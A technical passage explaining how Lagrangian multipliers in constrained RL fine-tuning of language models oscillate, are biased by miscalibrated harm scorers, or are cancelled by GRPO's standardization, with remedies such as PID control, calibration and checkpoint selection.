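At step 3 the multiplier is almost exactly right, but the policy has spent three steps learning under a weaker penalty and answers harmfully 89% of the time. The multiplier keeps rising while the mean cost is above the threshold, so by the time the harmful share is back to about half, the multiplier is nearly twice what it should be, and the policy overshoots and refuses too often. At step 10 the multiplier is about right again, but the policy now refuses 85% of the time. A logged multiplier close to its correct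 value is therefore weak evidence that the policy saved at that step is good.

The multiplier trails the cost by about a quarter of a cycle. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found the same lag when training simulated robots and explained that it is typical of a badly tuned controller that reacts only to accumulated error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a multiplier that reacts too slowly leads to violations, while one that reacts too aggressively makes the policy overly conservative.

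### Why the average can pass when the saved model fails

Each update adds the step size $\alpha$ times the current violation to the multiplier. Adding up $T$ updates gives a bound on the average violation:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[c] - \tau\big) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_T - \lambda_0}{\alpha\,T}$$

If the multiplier stays within a fixed range, the right-hand side shrinks toward zero as training continues, however widely the policy swings. In the toy run, the multiplier goes from 0 to 0.34 in the first 14 steps, so the average cost over those steps is 0.05. This corresponds to 52% harmful answers, though the individual policies range from 15% to 89%.

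A team could in principle deploy the average by picking a saved policy at random. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) points out that the guarantee then holds only in expectation over the random pick, not for the policy users get. Picking a new checkpoint for every response would achieve the average, but the team would have to keep many copies of a large model in service. Averaging the checkpoints' weights would not average their policies. Teams normally deploy one checkpoint, so they need either a good *last iterate* (the policy at the final step) or a way to find a better checkpoint.

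### When the best policy has to be random

In some constrained problems the swings are unavoidable. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in the middle, between them. From the middle it must move to one of the two regions, and from either region it can stay or return to the middle. The best policy chooses each move by flipping a fair coin, so the agent spends a third of its time in each location.

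No choice of multipliers makes that policy the only optimal one. If both multipliers are below 1, the agent returns to the middle whenever it can. If the larger one is above 1, the agent stays in the corresponding region forever. If both equal 1, all three locations give the same reward and every policy is equally good. Primal-dual training therefore switches between extreme policies that satisfy the requirements only on average over time. In one run, the policy switched about 8,000 training episodes after the multiplier passed 1, and the multiplier kept growing in the meantime.

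Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conclude that stopping such a run at a given step does not, in general, guarantee a near-optimal policy. They instead give the agent the multiplier as an input and continue updating the multiplier after deployment, so the agent keeps switching. This suits a patrol robot, but a chat assistant that worked this way would alternate between periods of harmful answers and periods of refusals.

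The toy language model has the same problem if there is no KL penalty. It always answers when $\lambda$ is below 1 and always refuses when $\lambda$ is above 1, although the best constrained policy does each half the time. The KL penalty fixes this because it leaves exactly one best policy for each multiplier. The share of full answers becomes

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{2 - 2\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

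which is 50% at $\lambda = 1$. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that when the best policy for the optimal multiplier is unique, the policies do approach the constrained optimum as the multiplier is updated.

With a small $\beta$, however, the policy is still very sensitive to the multiplier. Moving $\lambda$ from 0.9 to 1.1 lowers the harmful share from 55% to 45% at $\beta = 1$, from 88% to 12% at $\beta = 0.1$, and from nearly 100% to nearly zero at $\beta = 0.01$. A weakly regularized model therefore behaves almost like one with no KL penalty, even though its best policy is unique in theory.

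### What makes the cycle grow or fade

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, use a simpler problem to show why the last iterate can fail. Let $x$ stand for the policy's distance from the solution and $y$ for the multiplier's distance, with a number $\sigma$ that measures how strongly they affect each other. (This $\sigma$ is a singular value of a matrix, not the logistic function.) The objective is just $\sigma x y$, which $x$ tries to raise and $y$ tries to lower:

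$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\sigma\, y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - \alpha\sigma\, x_t$$

Each step moves at a right angle to the line from the current point to the solution, so the new point is always slightly farther away. The update matrix has eigenvalues $1 \pm i\alpha\sigma$, and the distance grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + \alpha^2\sigma^2}$ per step. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 1$, the distance is 1.64 times as large after 100 steps.

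These updates are simultaneous, because the update to $y$ uses the old $x$. Safe RLHF alternates the updates, as does the general framework in the same paper, which measures the constraint after updating the policy. Replacing $x_t$ with $x_{t+1}$ in the second update makes the product of the eigenvalues exactly 1. For $\alpha\sigma$ below 2, the two variables then circle the solution indefinitely without moving away on average.

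The example also has no KL penalty. Subtracting $\tfrac{\beta}{2}x^2$ from the objective is a rough substitute for one, and it changes the growth in the *squared* distance per step:

| | Simultaneous updates | Alternating updates |
|---|---|---|
| No KL penalty | $1 + \alpha^2\sigma^2$ | $1$ |
| Quadratic penalty | $1 - \alpha\beta + \alpha^2\sigma^2$ | $1 - \alpha\beta$ |

These are the squared magnitudes of the eigenvalues when the variables spiral around the solution. With simultaneous updates, the cycle dies out only if $\alpha\sigma^2 < \beta$. With alternating updates, any positive $\beta$ is enough if the steps are not very large. This local approximation describes small deviations from the solution, ignores sampling noise, and treats the KL penalty as quadratic, which is not exactly true.

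Even so, it can test the paper's stronger claim that standard primal-dual methods may fail to converge even when the KL penalty makes the policy's objective strongly concave (curved downward everywhere by at least a fixed amount). The claim holds for large steps, but with strong concavity the methods do converge locally if the steps are small enough or the updates alternate. The bilinear example can't show whether strong concavity ensures convergence, because its objective has no curvature.

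Li and colleagues also test a toy language model with two responses and a KL penalty. The policy may give the more rewarding response at most 30% of the time, which the reference policy already does. With $\beta = 0.05$ and steps of 0.6, they report that standard updates diverge. Near the solution, the coupling depends on the variance of the policy's choice, $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$. Simultaneous updates therefore converge only if $0.21\alpha < 0.05$, which requires a multiplier step $\alpha$ below about 0.24. At 0.6, deviations grow by about 2.3% per step. With alternating updates at the same step size, they would shrink by about 1.5% per step. The divergence probably comes from large simultaneous steps, and a smaller multiplier step would also have prevented it.

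Delay in the cost signal makes the oscillation harder to damp. For small step sizes, each additional step of delay adds roughly another $\alpha^2\sigma^2$ to the growth factor. If the moving average that Dai and colleagues use weighted eight batches equally, it would lag by about 3.5 steps, and the condition for damping would tighten to roughly $3.5\,\alpha\sigma^2 < \beta$. Smoothing the cost to reduce noise can therefore bring the oscillation back.

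### Optimistic updates

Optimistic primal-dual training tries to remove the lag by having each side respond to a prediction of the other. Li and colleagues keep a main policy $\hat\pi_t$ and a main multiplier $\hat\lambda_t$, along with predicted versions $\pi_t$ and $\lambda_t$. Each iteration has four updates:

$$\begin{aligned}
\pi_t &= \arg\max_\pi \; L(\pi, \lambda_{t-1}) - \eta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi_t) \\
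\lambda_t &= \max\!\big(0,\; \hat\lambda_t + \alpha\,(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{t-1}}[c] - \tau)\big) \\
\hat\pi_{t+1} &= \arg\max_\pi \; L(\pi, \lambda_t) - \eta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi_t) \\
\hat\lambda_{t+1} &= \max\!\big(0,\; \hat\lambda_t + \alpha\,(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[c] - \tau)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

The algorithm first takes a trial policy step using the previous predicted multiplier, and a trial multiplier step using the previous predicted policy's cost. It then takes the real steps from the main policy and multiplier, using the new predictions. The coefficient $\eta$ keeps each policy step small and is separate from the KL penalty toward the reference policy. The method uses the predicted policy only to estimate cost, so it needs extra sampled responses but no policy gradient at that policy.

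In the bilinear problem, after a brief start-up period, these updates multiply the squared distance by

$$\frac{1 + \sqrt{1 - 4\alpha^2\sigma^2}}{2}$$

per step. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 1$, the distance after 100 steps is about 0.6 times its starting value, where the simultaneous updates made it 1.64 times as large. No KL penalty is needed for this.

The convergence theorem has three main assumptions. Slater's condition must hold, all rewards and costs must be bounded, and the reference policy must give every possible response at least some probability $p_{\min} > 0$. With suitable step sizes, the main policy and multiplier then satisfy

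$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^\star \,\|\, \hat\pi_t)\big] + (\lambda^\star - \hat\lambda_t)^2 \;\le\; C\rho^{\,t-1}, \qquad 0 < \rho < 1$$

where $C$ is a constant. This is a guarantee for the last iterate, and the error shrinks by at least a fixed proportion per step.

For a neural network, the guarantee is weaker. The policy converges to a neighborhood of the best policy the network can represent, and the size of that neighborhood depends on the errors in each update and on $p_{\min}$. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the least likely 100-token response has a probability of at most $10^{-450}$, so the bound may be of little use for predicting how close a model will get to that policy.

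The language-model experiment uses a simpler method than the theorem. Li and colleagues trained a reproduction of Alpaca-7B with the public Safe RLHF reward and cost models, using PPO for the policy. They predicted the next update only for the multiplier, by replacing its gradient $g_t$ with $2g_t - g_{t-1}$ and applying the result to $\log\lambda$. They chose a multiplier step size of 0.5 to make the standard method unstable, whereas Dai and colleagues used 0.01 to 0.04.

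The optimistic version ended within its safety constraint with a competitive reward, while the standard version was less safe at the end. On the test prompts, the optimistic version had better average scores for both reward and safety. This suggests that the prediction helps when the multiplier moves too fast. The results don't show that the optimistic version is better than a standard run with a well-chosen step size, and the harm rate can't be determined from the reported averages.

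### Damping the multiplier directly

The rule $2g_t - g_{t-1}$ resembles a standard tool from control engineering. Stooke and colleagues observe that the usual multiplier update is *integral control*, because the multiplier is a running total of past violations. They add two faster terms to make a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller:

$$\lambda_t = \max\!\big(0,\; K_P\, g_t + K_I\, I_t + K_D \max(J_t - J_{t-1},\, 0)\big)$$

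Here $J_t$ is the current mean cost, $g_t = J_t - \tau$ is the violation, and $I_t$ is the running total of violations, kept at or above zero. The proportional term responds to a violation immediately. The derivative term responds when the cost is rising, even if it is still below the threshold. Without the derivative term and the limits at zero, each step changes the multiplier by

$$K_I\, g_t + K_P\,(g_t - g_{t-1})$$

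Suppose $K_I = 0.04$ and $K_P = 0.1$, and the mean cost falls from 5 above the threshold to 3 above it. Integral control alone would raise the multiplier by 0.12. The proportional term subtracts 0.2, so the multiplier starts to fall while the mean cost is still above the threshold. Setting $K_P = K_I$ gives the rule that Li and colleagues applied to $\log\lambda$, so their language-model experiment is effectively a test of proportional-integral control.

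Stooke and colleagues tested the controller with PPO in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move to goals while avoiding hazards. With integral control alone, costs in most environments either oscillated or overshot and settled slowly. Raising $K_I$ eventually removed the oscillation but lowered the reward, apparently because the multiplier jumped between extremes. Adding the proportional term reduced violations and kept the reward high over a wide range of $K_I$. In one of the harder tasks, the derivative term also removed the remaining overshoot.

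The right controller settings depend on the scale of the rewards. If every reward becomes ten times larger, the correct multiplier does too, and the controller's coefficients must be increased to match. Stooke and colleagues avoid this by rescaling the cost gradient to the same size as the reward gradient. With this rescaling, the learning curves in their tests were almost identical for reward scales from 0.1 to 10. A language-model team that retrains its reward model between rounds could use the same correction.

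The *augmented Lagrangian* is an older way to get a similar effect. It adds a quadratic penalty for violations, so the policy update uses the weight

$$\max\!\big(0,\; \lambda + \kappa\,(\mathbb{E}[c] - \tau)\big)$$

in place of $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, $\kappa = 0.2$ and a mean cost 5 above the threshold, the weight on cost is 1.1 right away, without waiting for the multiplier to grow. It falls again as the violation shrinks. Because the penalty applies to the mean cost, it still allows safety compensation.

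In the quadratic approximation, this penalty adds $\kappa\sigma^2$ to $\beta$, so it damps the cycle as a stronger KL penalty would, without holding the policy closer to the reference model. In Li and colleagues' two-response problem, a $\kappa$ above about 0.36 would stop the simultaneous updates from diverging at their original step size.

Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, prove that for constraints requiring exact equality, proportional-integral control and the augmented Lagrangian produce the same sequence of policies if $K_P = \kappa$ and the starting values match. For limits such as a maximum cost, the sequences can differ, but both methods are locally stable at the same solutions, provided every tight constraint has a strictly positive multiplier there. A large enough coefficient removes the oscillation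 near a solution, but one that is too large can slow convergence.

Their result assumes one policy step per multiplier update. PPO usually takes several gradient steps on each batch, and after the first step, proportional-integral control only optimizes the ordinary Lagrangian with a fixed $\lambda$. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian in that case because it recalculates the penalty as the policy changes. Their experiments use small synthetic problems, so the advantage for language models is still a prediction.

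*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) uses a similar correction that is active only while the policy is over its limit. The correction is stronger where the cost responds weakly to changes in the policy and weaker where a small change could overshoot. The paper reports faster recovery from violations on simulated navigation and movement tasks. It also measures how long a policy takes to get back within its limit and how often it violates the limit during training, both of which a language-model team could log.

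All these methods react faster to the measured cost, including its noise. In the earlier example, where the standard error was about 0.9 per batch, $K_P = 0.1$ would move the multiplier by about 0.09 by chance alone. Stooke and colleagues therefore smooth their proportional and derivative terms, although too much smoothing would bring back the delay.

### What language-model runs show

Published multiplier curves from language-model training vary widely. In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models that take both images and text. They found that basic multiplier updates could make the model collapse, so they capped the multiplier. In their published run, the multiplier quickly rose to the cap, stayed there, then oscillated along with the reward and cost, and finally fell to zero. They describe the probability of unsafe responses as falling steadily during fine-tuning, so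 the oscillation may have had little effect on the overall trend.

*DiveR-CT* (2024), which trains a language model to write adversarial prompts, reports that both the cost and the multiplier oscillate, with a slight delay between them. By contrast, Liu and colleagues show the multiplier in constrained DPO settling by the eighth or ninth epoch. Their method trains the policy before each multiplier update, which gives the policy time to adjust to the current multiplier.

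Oscillation therefore occurs in language-model training, but there is very little direct evidence that it changes how many harmful responses a finished model gives. The published curves mostly track average scores from a cost model, which can change even when the harm rate doesn't. A convincing test would compare checkpoints from different points in a cycle by having people, or a classifier not used in training, count the harmful responses from each. Until someone runs such a test, the reasons to worry about oscillation come mainly from theory and robot experiments.

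### Choosing a checkpoint

Even so, a team can protect itself with little extra effort by choosing a checkpoint based on held-out constraint values instead of keeping the last one. It saves checkpoints regularly, runs each one on prompts not used in training, and measures the constrained quantity. It then keeps the most helpful checkpoint among those that meet the limit with a margin for sampling error.

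In the toy run, seven of the first 17 steps meet the limit of 50% harmful answers, and the most helpful of them is step 7, at 47%. That is close to the best possible policy, even though the multiplier at that step is 1.83 and the run is far from settled. The last checkpoint answers harmfully 81% of the time. Checkpoints have to be frequent enough, though. Saving only steps 5, 10 and 15 would have left just one model that meets the limit, step 10, which refuses 85% of the time.

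If the team has promised a harm rate, it should count harmful responses rather than rely on the mean cost that drove the multiplier. *Safety as a Budget* found that a scorer's bias, rather than the budget, can determine how the multiplier behaves. That bias would also affect a checkpoint test that used the same scorer. Human labels on a sample of the held-out responses would reveal the bias. The team should also measure refusals on harmless prompts, since a checkpoint from the overcautious part of the cycle can easily pass a harm test.

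Testing many checkpoints makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so the team should use one set of prompts to choose a checkpoint and test it once on a fresh set. If no checkpoint passes, the team should train again with a slower or better-damped multiplier rather than keep the last checkpoint, which failed the same test as the others.

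## When the multiplier falls to zero, hits its cap or never reaches the policy

Even after the multiplier stops oscillating, the policy can still produce far more harm than the team intended. *Safety as a Budget*, a November 2026 study of GRPO with harm limits, traces this to two faults. The scorer may give the wrong average cost, and GRPO may cancel the multiplier before it affects the policy.

### Three places the multiplier can come to rest

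The study sets one budget for harmful answers to harmful prompts and another for refusals of benign prompts. Each budget has its own multiplier, which changes after every training step:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \min\big(\lambda_{\max},\; \max(0,\; \lambda + 0.5\,(\hat g - \varepsilon))\big)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the budget, $\hat g$ is a moving average of the rate that the scorer estimates, and the cap $\lambda_{\max}$ is 10. Let $h$ be the true rate and $b$ the scorer's bias, so that the estimate is $h + b$. Training can only come to rest where the update no longer changes $\lambda$, which leaves three possibilities:

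| State | Multiplier | Estimated rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interior | between 0 and the cap | $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon - b$ |
| Inactive | 0 | at most $\varepsilon$ | at most $\varepsilon - b$ |
| Saturated | at the cap | at least $\varepsilon$ | at least $\varepsilon - b$ |

In the interior state, the actual harm rate is $\varepsilon - b$ instead of $\varepsilon$. With a budget of 10%, 14% of answers are harmful if the scorer reads 4 points too low, and 6% if it reads 4 points too high. The training log looks the same in both cases. Because the penalty is proportional to the scorer's estimate, the harmful answers most likely to remain are those the scorer rates as safe.

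When the multiplier is zero, the constraint has no effect on the policy update. Complementary slackness allows this when the policy is actually within its limit, but a scorer that underestimates harm can also bring the multiplier to zero. The reward alone then determines which harmful answers remain.

The saturated state occurs when $\varepsilon - b$ is below any rate the policy can reach. If the bias is 16 points and the budget is 10%, the true rate would have to be −6% to meet the constraint. In this state, the cap determines how much harm remains, and a small change to the budget has no effect.

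These results describe where training can stop, not whether it gets there. Several of the study's runs ended while a multiplier was still moving.

### Why a good scorer can have the wrong average

GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so it needs a scorer that ranks them correctly. The multiplier update needs the scorer's average to be correct, and a correct ranking doesn't guarantee that. For example, cubing every probability preserves the ranking but lowers the average, because a score of 0.5 becomes 0.125.

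Researchers have found this gap in several scorers. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier, separates safe from unsafe text well but gives unreliable probabilities. *Safety as a Budget* uses two scorers, one of which is Jev, a model TypeSafe released in September 2026 to answer set questions with probabilities. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports that Jev's multiple-choice probabilities are well calibrated, but that it answers yes too often when several labels could apply to one text. *Beyond Ranking* (2026) tested Jev and other models on judging documents' relevance to a query, and none gave calibrated probabilities without correction. A team therefore has to check a scorer on the exact question it will use in training.

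The bias can also change as the policy improves. Suppose the scorer gives harmful answers an average probability of 0.8 and safe answers an average of 0.05. If the true harm rate is $h$, the estimate is

$$\hat g = 0.8\,h + 0.05\,(1 - h)$$

The estimate is slightly too low when 30% of answers are harmful (27.5%) and too high when 5% are (8.75%). With a 10% budget, training would settle at a true harm rate of 6.7%. With a budget below 5%, the multiplier would always rise to its cap, because the estimate would be 5% even for a policy that never gave a harmful answer.

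*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solve the same equation for $h$ to correct the rates that a yes-or-no judge reports. A team could apply this correction during training too, as long as the two averages stay roughly constant while the policy changes.

*Safety as a Budget* uses a more flexible correction called an isotonic map, a step function that never decreases. It fits the map to labeled responses from different stages of a run without budgets, so that the map covers more than the starting policy. About 200 labels per question reduced the bias to around 1 point.

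The map changes only the penalty and the estimated rate. The base reward still uses the raw score, because a step function gives many responses the same score and GRPO learns nothing from ties. In a one-seed test with Jev, applying the map to the base reward as well raised harm from 5.7% to 7.0%.

### How a biased refusal score weakened the harm budget

The main experiment trained Qwen3-VL-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model that takes images and text, for 80 steps. At each step, the model wrote four responses to each of eight prompts. The training set had 120 harmful prompts, which the model answered harmfully only some of the time before training, and 200 benign prompts that look risky. The scorer was a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, with no extra training.

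A separate language model then judged the responses to 1,037 held-out adversarial prompts. Both budgets were 10%, and the runs with budgets used a version of GRPO that keeps the multiplier. The results are averages over three seeds, with the multipliers taken from the last 15 steps:

| Training | Harm multiplier | Refusal multiplier | Held-out harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, no budget | none | none | 8.9% |
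| Budgets with raw scores | 2.10 | 2.42 | 7.6% |
| Budgets with calibrated scores | 1.92 | 0.00 | 4.8% |

On benign prompts, the scorer's average refusal probability was 0.18, although the judge labeled only 2% of the responses as refusals. The refusal multiplier therefore rose unnecessarily. The resulting pressure against refusing apparently carried over to harmful prompts and offset most of the harm penalty. The harm multiplier ended at about 2 with either kind of score, so watching it alone would not have revealed the fault.

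The refusal multiplier never reached its cap because the runs were too short. An estimate 0.08 over the budget adds 0.04 to the multiplier per step, or 3.2 over 80 steps. Reaching the cap of 10 would take 250 steps. If the policy can never meet the budget, a short run shows only a steadily rising multiplier.

One of the study's simpler repairs was to drop the refusal budget. Over three seeds with a different version of GRPO, this left harm at 9.1%, compared with 6.1% when both scores were calibrated. Correcting the harm score also matters because the raw scorer underestimated harm by 24 points early in training.

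Calibration helped more on HADES, a benchmark that hides harmful intent in optimized images. Harm was 28.9% without a budget, 23.6% with raw scores and 12.8% with calibrated ones. The last figure is still above 10% because the budget applies only to the training prompts.

The judge that measured harm also supplied the labels for the map, which could favor the calibrated models. The improvement held when the labels came from a different model, Llama-3.3-70B, and when a stricter judge was also given the images. A human annotator labeled 200 responses and agreed well with the main judge, but that judge flagged only 72% of the responses the annotator considered harmful.

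The level of harm is less certain than the improvement. For one calibrated model, estimated harm was 7.1% using the main judge, 8.2% when projected from the annotator's labels, and 12.6% using the image-reading judge. The model is therefore within a 10% budget by the first two estimates but over it by the third.

The evidence also comes almost entirely from a 2-billion-parameter model, with at most three seeds. In a test on an 8-billion-parameter model that already met the budget, the calibrated multipliers correctly stayed at zero, while using raw scores raised harm from 3.7% to 4.7%.

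### Forcing the multiplier to its cap or to zero

To test the three states directly, *Safety as a Budget* distorted Jev's probabilities without changing their order. Raising each probability to the power 0.3 inflates it, turning 0.1 into 0.5. Cubing deflates it. The distortions affected only the penalty and the estimated rate. The harm figures are averages over three seeds, and the multipliers come from one of them:

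| Probabilities | Harm multiplier | Refusal multiplier | Held-out harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated | 10 | 10 | 7.1% |
| Unchanged | 1.42 | 0.45 | 7.5% |
| Calibrated | 1.84 | 0.00 | 5.8% |
| Deflated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 12.2% |

Every seed reached the state the theory predicts. With deflated probabilities, the constraint's multiplier fell to zero and harm was no lower than without a budget. The multiplier for the average limit in the earlier two-prompt example also fell to zero, but there the measured cost was correct and the limit was too loose.

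With inflated probabilities, the harm multiplier was about seven times its usual size, yet harm was nearly the same as with unchanged scores. One likely reason is that the refusal multiplier was also at its cap and pushed the model to answer. A multiplier at its cap indicates a problem and doesn't mean that the model is especially safe.

The study also varied the harm budget, using Jev's unchanged probabilities and a single seed:

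| Harm budget | Final estimate | Final multiplier | Held-out harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | none | 12.2% |
| 20% | 15% | 0.00 | 12.0% |
| 10% | 12% | 1.42 | 7.6% |
| 5% | 9% | 3.78 | 6.5% |

Tighter budgets gave less harm, but the constraint was not in the same state in every run. The 20% budget had been inactive since step 53. The 5% budget had still not been met at step 80, when its multiplier was still rising, and training settled only in a 120-step run. Across three seeds, the 10% budget lowered harm by 4.6, 5.7 and only 0.2 points, so the 1.1-point gap between the two tightest budgets could be chance.

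### Why the final multiplier doesn't describe the policy

In the run with the 10% budget, the multiplier rose to 2, then fell and settled at 1.42. The study trained two more models with the multiplier fixed, one at each value. At 2, held-out harm was 8.1%, statistically indistinguishable from the original run's 7.6%. At 1.42, harm was 12.0%, about the same as with no budget.

This seems to contradict the theory, in which a weight fixed at the optimal multiplier gives the same best policy as an adapted one. But the theory is about fully trained policies. During training, each step changes the log-odds of a harmful answer relative to a safe one by roughly $s(\Delta r - \lambda_t \Delta c)$, where $s$ is the step size and $\Delta r$ and $\Delta c$ are the harmful answer's extra reward and cost. Leaving out the KL penalty, the total change after $T$ steps is

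$$u_T - u_0 = s\,T\,\big(\Delta r - \bar\lambda\,\Delta c\big)$$

where $\bar\lambda$ is the multiplier's average over the run. Its final value has no special role.

The KL penalty erases the effect of early steps, but slowly when $\beta$ is small. With the study's $\beta$ of 0.02 and the earlier toy run's step size of 0.5, half of an early step's effect would remain after 69 steps. Pressure applied at the start of an 80-step run therefore still affects the policy at the end.

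The study's own figures fit this explanation fairly well:

| Multiplier | Average over the run | Drop in harm, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted | 1.33 | 0.2 |
| Fixed | 1.42 | 0.2 |
| Adapted | 1.60 | 4.6 |
| Fixed | 2.00 | 4.1 |
| Adapted | 2.36 | 5.7 |

The jump between 1.42 and 1.60 is suspiciously large for such a small change in the average. Each row is a single run, so chance probably contributed.

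*SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot-control models with a similar multiplier, also found that early values matter. When the multiplier started at 0.1, 0.2 or 0.6, the robot finished one task without a collision 38%, 58% or 26% of the time, respectively. At the final slack of about 0.1 and a multiplier learning rate of 0.05, a multiplier that started at 0.6 would need about 120 policy updates to fall to zero, but these runs had only 20 to 100.

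Longer training might make the multiplier's path less important. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) compared a well-chosen fixed multiplier with two automatic update rules, training simulated robots for 35 million steps on each of eight tasks. Over ten seeds, no method was consistently best. But the study did not fix the multiplier at the value where an adapted run had settled, so the 12.0% result still needs a direct test with longer training.

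### How GRPO cancels the multiplier

Everything so far assumes that a larger multiplier changes the policy update. In standard GRPO it may not. On a harmful prompt, the study's base reward for response $i$ is $1 - p_i$, where $p_i$ is the scorer's probability of harm. Subtracting the penalty $\lambda p_i$ gives

$$r_i = 1 - (1+\lambda)\,p_i$$

Standardizing these rewards within the group puts the factor $1+\lambda$ in both the numerator and the denominator:

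$$A_i = \frac{-(1+\lambda)(p_i - \bar p)}{(1+\lambda)\,\mathrm{std}(p)} = -\frac{p_i - \bar p}{\mathrm{std}(p)}$$

Suppose one of four responses has a harm probability of 0.9 and the others have 0.1. The advantages are −1.73 for the harmful response and +0.58 for the others, whether $\lambda$ is 0 or 1,000. Without division by the standard deviation, they would be −0.6 and +0.2 at $\lambda = 0$, and −3.0 and +1.0 at $\lambda = 4$.

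The multiplier then rises without effect. In three runs of standard GRPO with calibrated budgets, it climbed to between 3.2 and 4.7 while the estimated harm rate stayed at 15% to 21%. Held-out harm was 10.2%, compared with 8.9% without a budget. The cancellation was not exact in these runs because calibration changed the penalty but not the base reward. However, the penalty and the base reward still ranked the responses in almost the same order.

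When helpfulness and harm have separate scores, as in Safe RLHF, the cancellation is only partial. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 can change which responses GRPO favors. But once the harm score dominates the total, the advantages depend almost entirely on it, so raising $\lambda$ from 10 to 100 changes them very little.

*Safety as a Budget* compared four ways of computing the advantage, with one seed each and the open scorer:

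| Advantage | No budget | Raw scores | Calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardize the total within each group | 8.0% | not tested | 10.6% |
| Divide by the whole batch's standard deviation | 8.3% | 7.7% | 7.5% |
| Subtract the group mean only | 13.3% | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| Standardize reward and cost separately | 8.0% | 7.4% | 5.0% |

Dividing by the batch's standard deviation doesn't solve the problem. A larger multiplier increases that standard deviation, which mostly shrinks the updates on benign prompts instead of strengthening those on harmful ones.

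Subtracting only the mean keeps the factor $1+\lambda$ but weakens training. The standard deviation of scores between 0 and 1 is never much above 0.5, so dividing by it normally makes the updates larger. Without that division, harm with no budget was 13.3% instead of 8.0%, and part of the multiplier's effect was to offset this increase.

Removing the standard deviation may not suit every task. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained models to call software tools with one reward for correctness and another for format. Without the standard deviation, the gains in correctness were similar, but the format reward failed to converge. Their method standardizes each reward separately, adds the results and then standardizes the total over the batch.

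### Constrained GRPO

Separate standardization is also the method of Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. Their multipliers and the weight on the reward always add up to 1, so no multiplier can exceed 1. With a single cost $C$, the total score is $S = \lambda_R R - \lambda_C C$. Let $Z_R$ and $Z_C$ be the reward and cost after standardizing each within the group. Standardizing the total gives

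$$A = \frac{\lambda_R\,\sigma_R}{\sigma_S}\,Z_R - \frac{\lambda_C\,\sigma_C}{\sigma_S}\,Z_C$$

where each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation within the group. The effective weight on cost is therefore $\lambda_C\sigma_C/\sigma_S$, not $\lambda_C$.

Suppose the reward has a weight of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.05, while the cost has a weight of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The cost should count for a quarter as much as the reward, but it counts for two and a half times as much. If costs vary less than rewards, the constraint is weaker than its multiplier implies.

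Girgis and colleagues also calculate how the policy gradient responds to a multiplier. Let $N_R$ and $N_C$ be the parts of the gradient that come from reward and cost before scaling. With the reward's weight fixed at 1, the gradient is $g = (N_R - \lambda N_C)/\sigma_S$, and its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial \lambda} = -\frac{N_C}{\sigma_S} + \frac{N_R - \lambda N_C}{\sigma_S^3}\,\mathrm{Cov}(S, C)$$

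The term $-N_C/\sigma_S$ has the intended effect of increasing the pressure against cost. The other term appears because $\sigma_S$ also depends on $\lambda$, and it rescales the whole update, including the reward and any other constraints. If the reward is $1 - C$, as on the harmful prompts in *Safety as a Budget*, the two terms cancel and the derivative is zero.

Constrained GRPO avoids the shared $\sigma_S$ by using

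$$A = \lambda_R Z_R - \lambda_C Z_C$$

The multiplier now has the same effect whatever the spread of the costs. But this is no longer exactly the original constrained problem, as Girgis and colleagues acknowledge. A group whose harm probabilities range from 0.01 to 0.02 can affect the policy update as much as one whose probabilities range from 0.1 to 0.9. The multiplier also no longer measures how much reward would be lost by making the threshold slightly stricter.

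They tested the method on three tasks, none of which involved harmful text. In a small grid world, an agent had to reach a goal while keeping its rates of stepping on lava and running low on battery at or below 1%. Standardizing the total drove both violation rates almost to zero, even though the multipliers were small. Training was also less stable across five seeds. Separate standardization let the rates rise toward the limit, which left the agent freer to reach its goal.

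The driving experiment had the opposite problem. Girgis and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan routes, with a 99% target for staying on drivable road. When they standardized the total, the multiplier for this constraint rose almost to its maximum of 1, but compliance never reached the target and the model kept improving its progress along the route instead. On real test scenes, compliance was 88.7% with this method and 92.8% with separate standardization.

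For grade-school math problems, the goal was short answers and the constraints covered correctness and format. All the runs met their correctness targets on the training set but missed them on the test set:

| Model size | Target | Standardize the total | Standardize separately | PPO with a multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 64.0% | 71.2% | 60.4% |
| 3 billion | 90% | 75.1% | 80.2% | 64.2% |
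| 7 billion | 95% | 73.1% | 88.7% | 89.1% |

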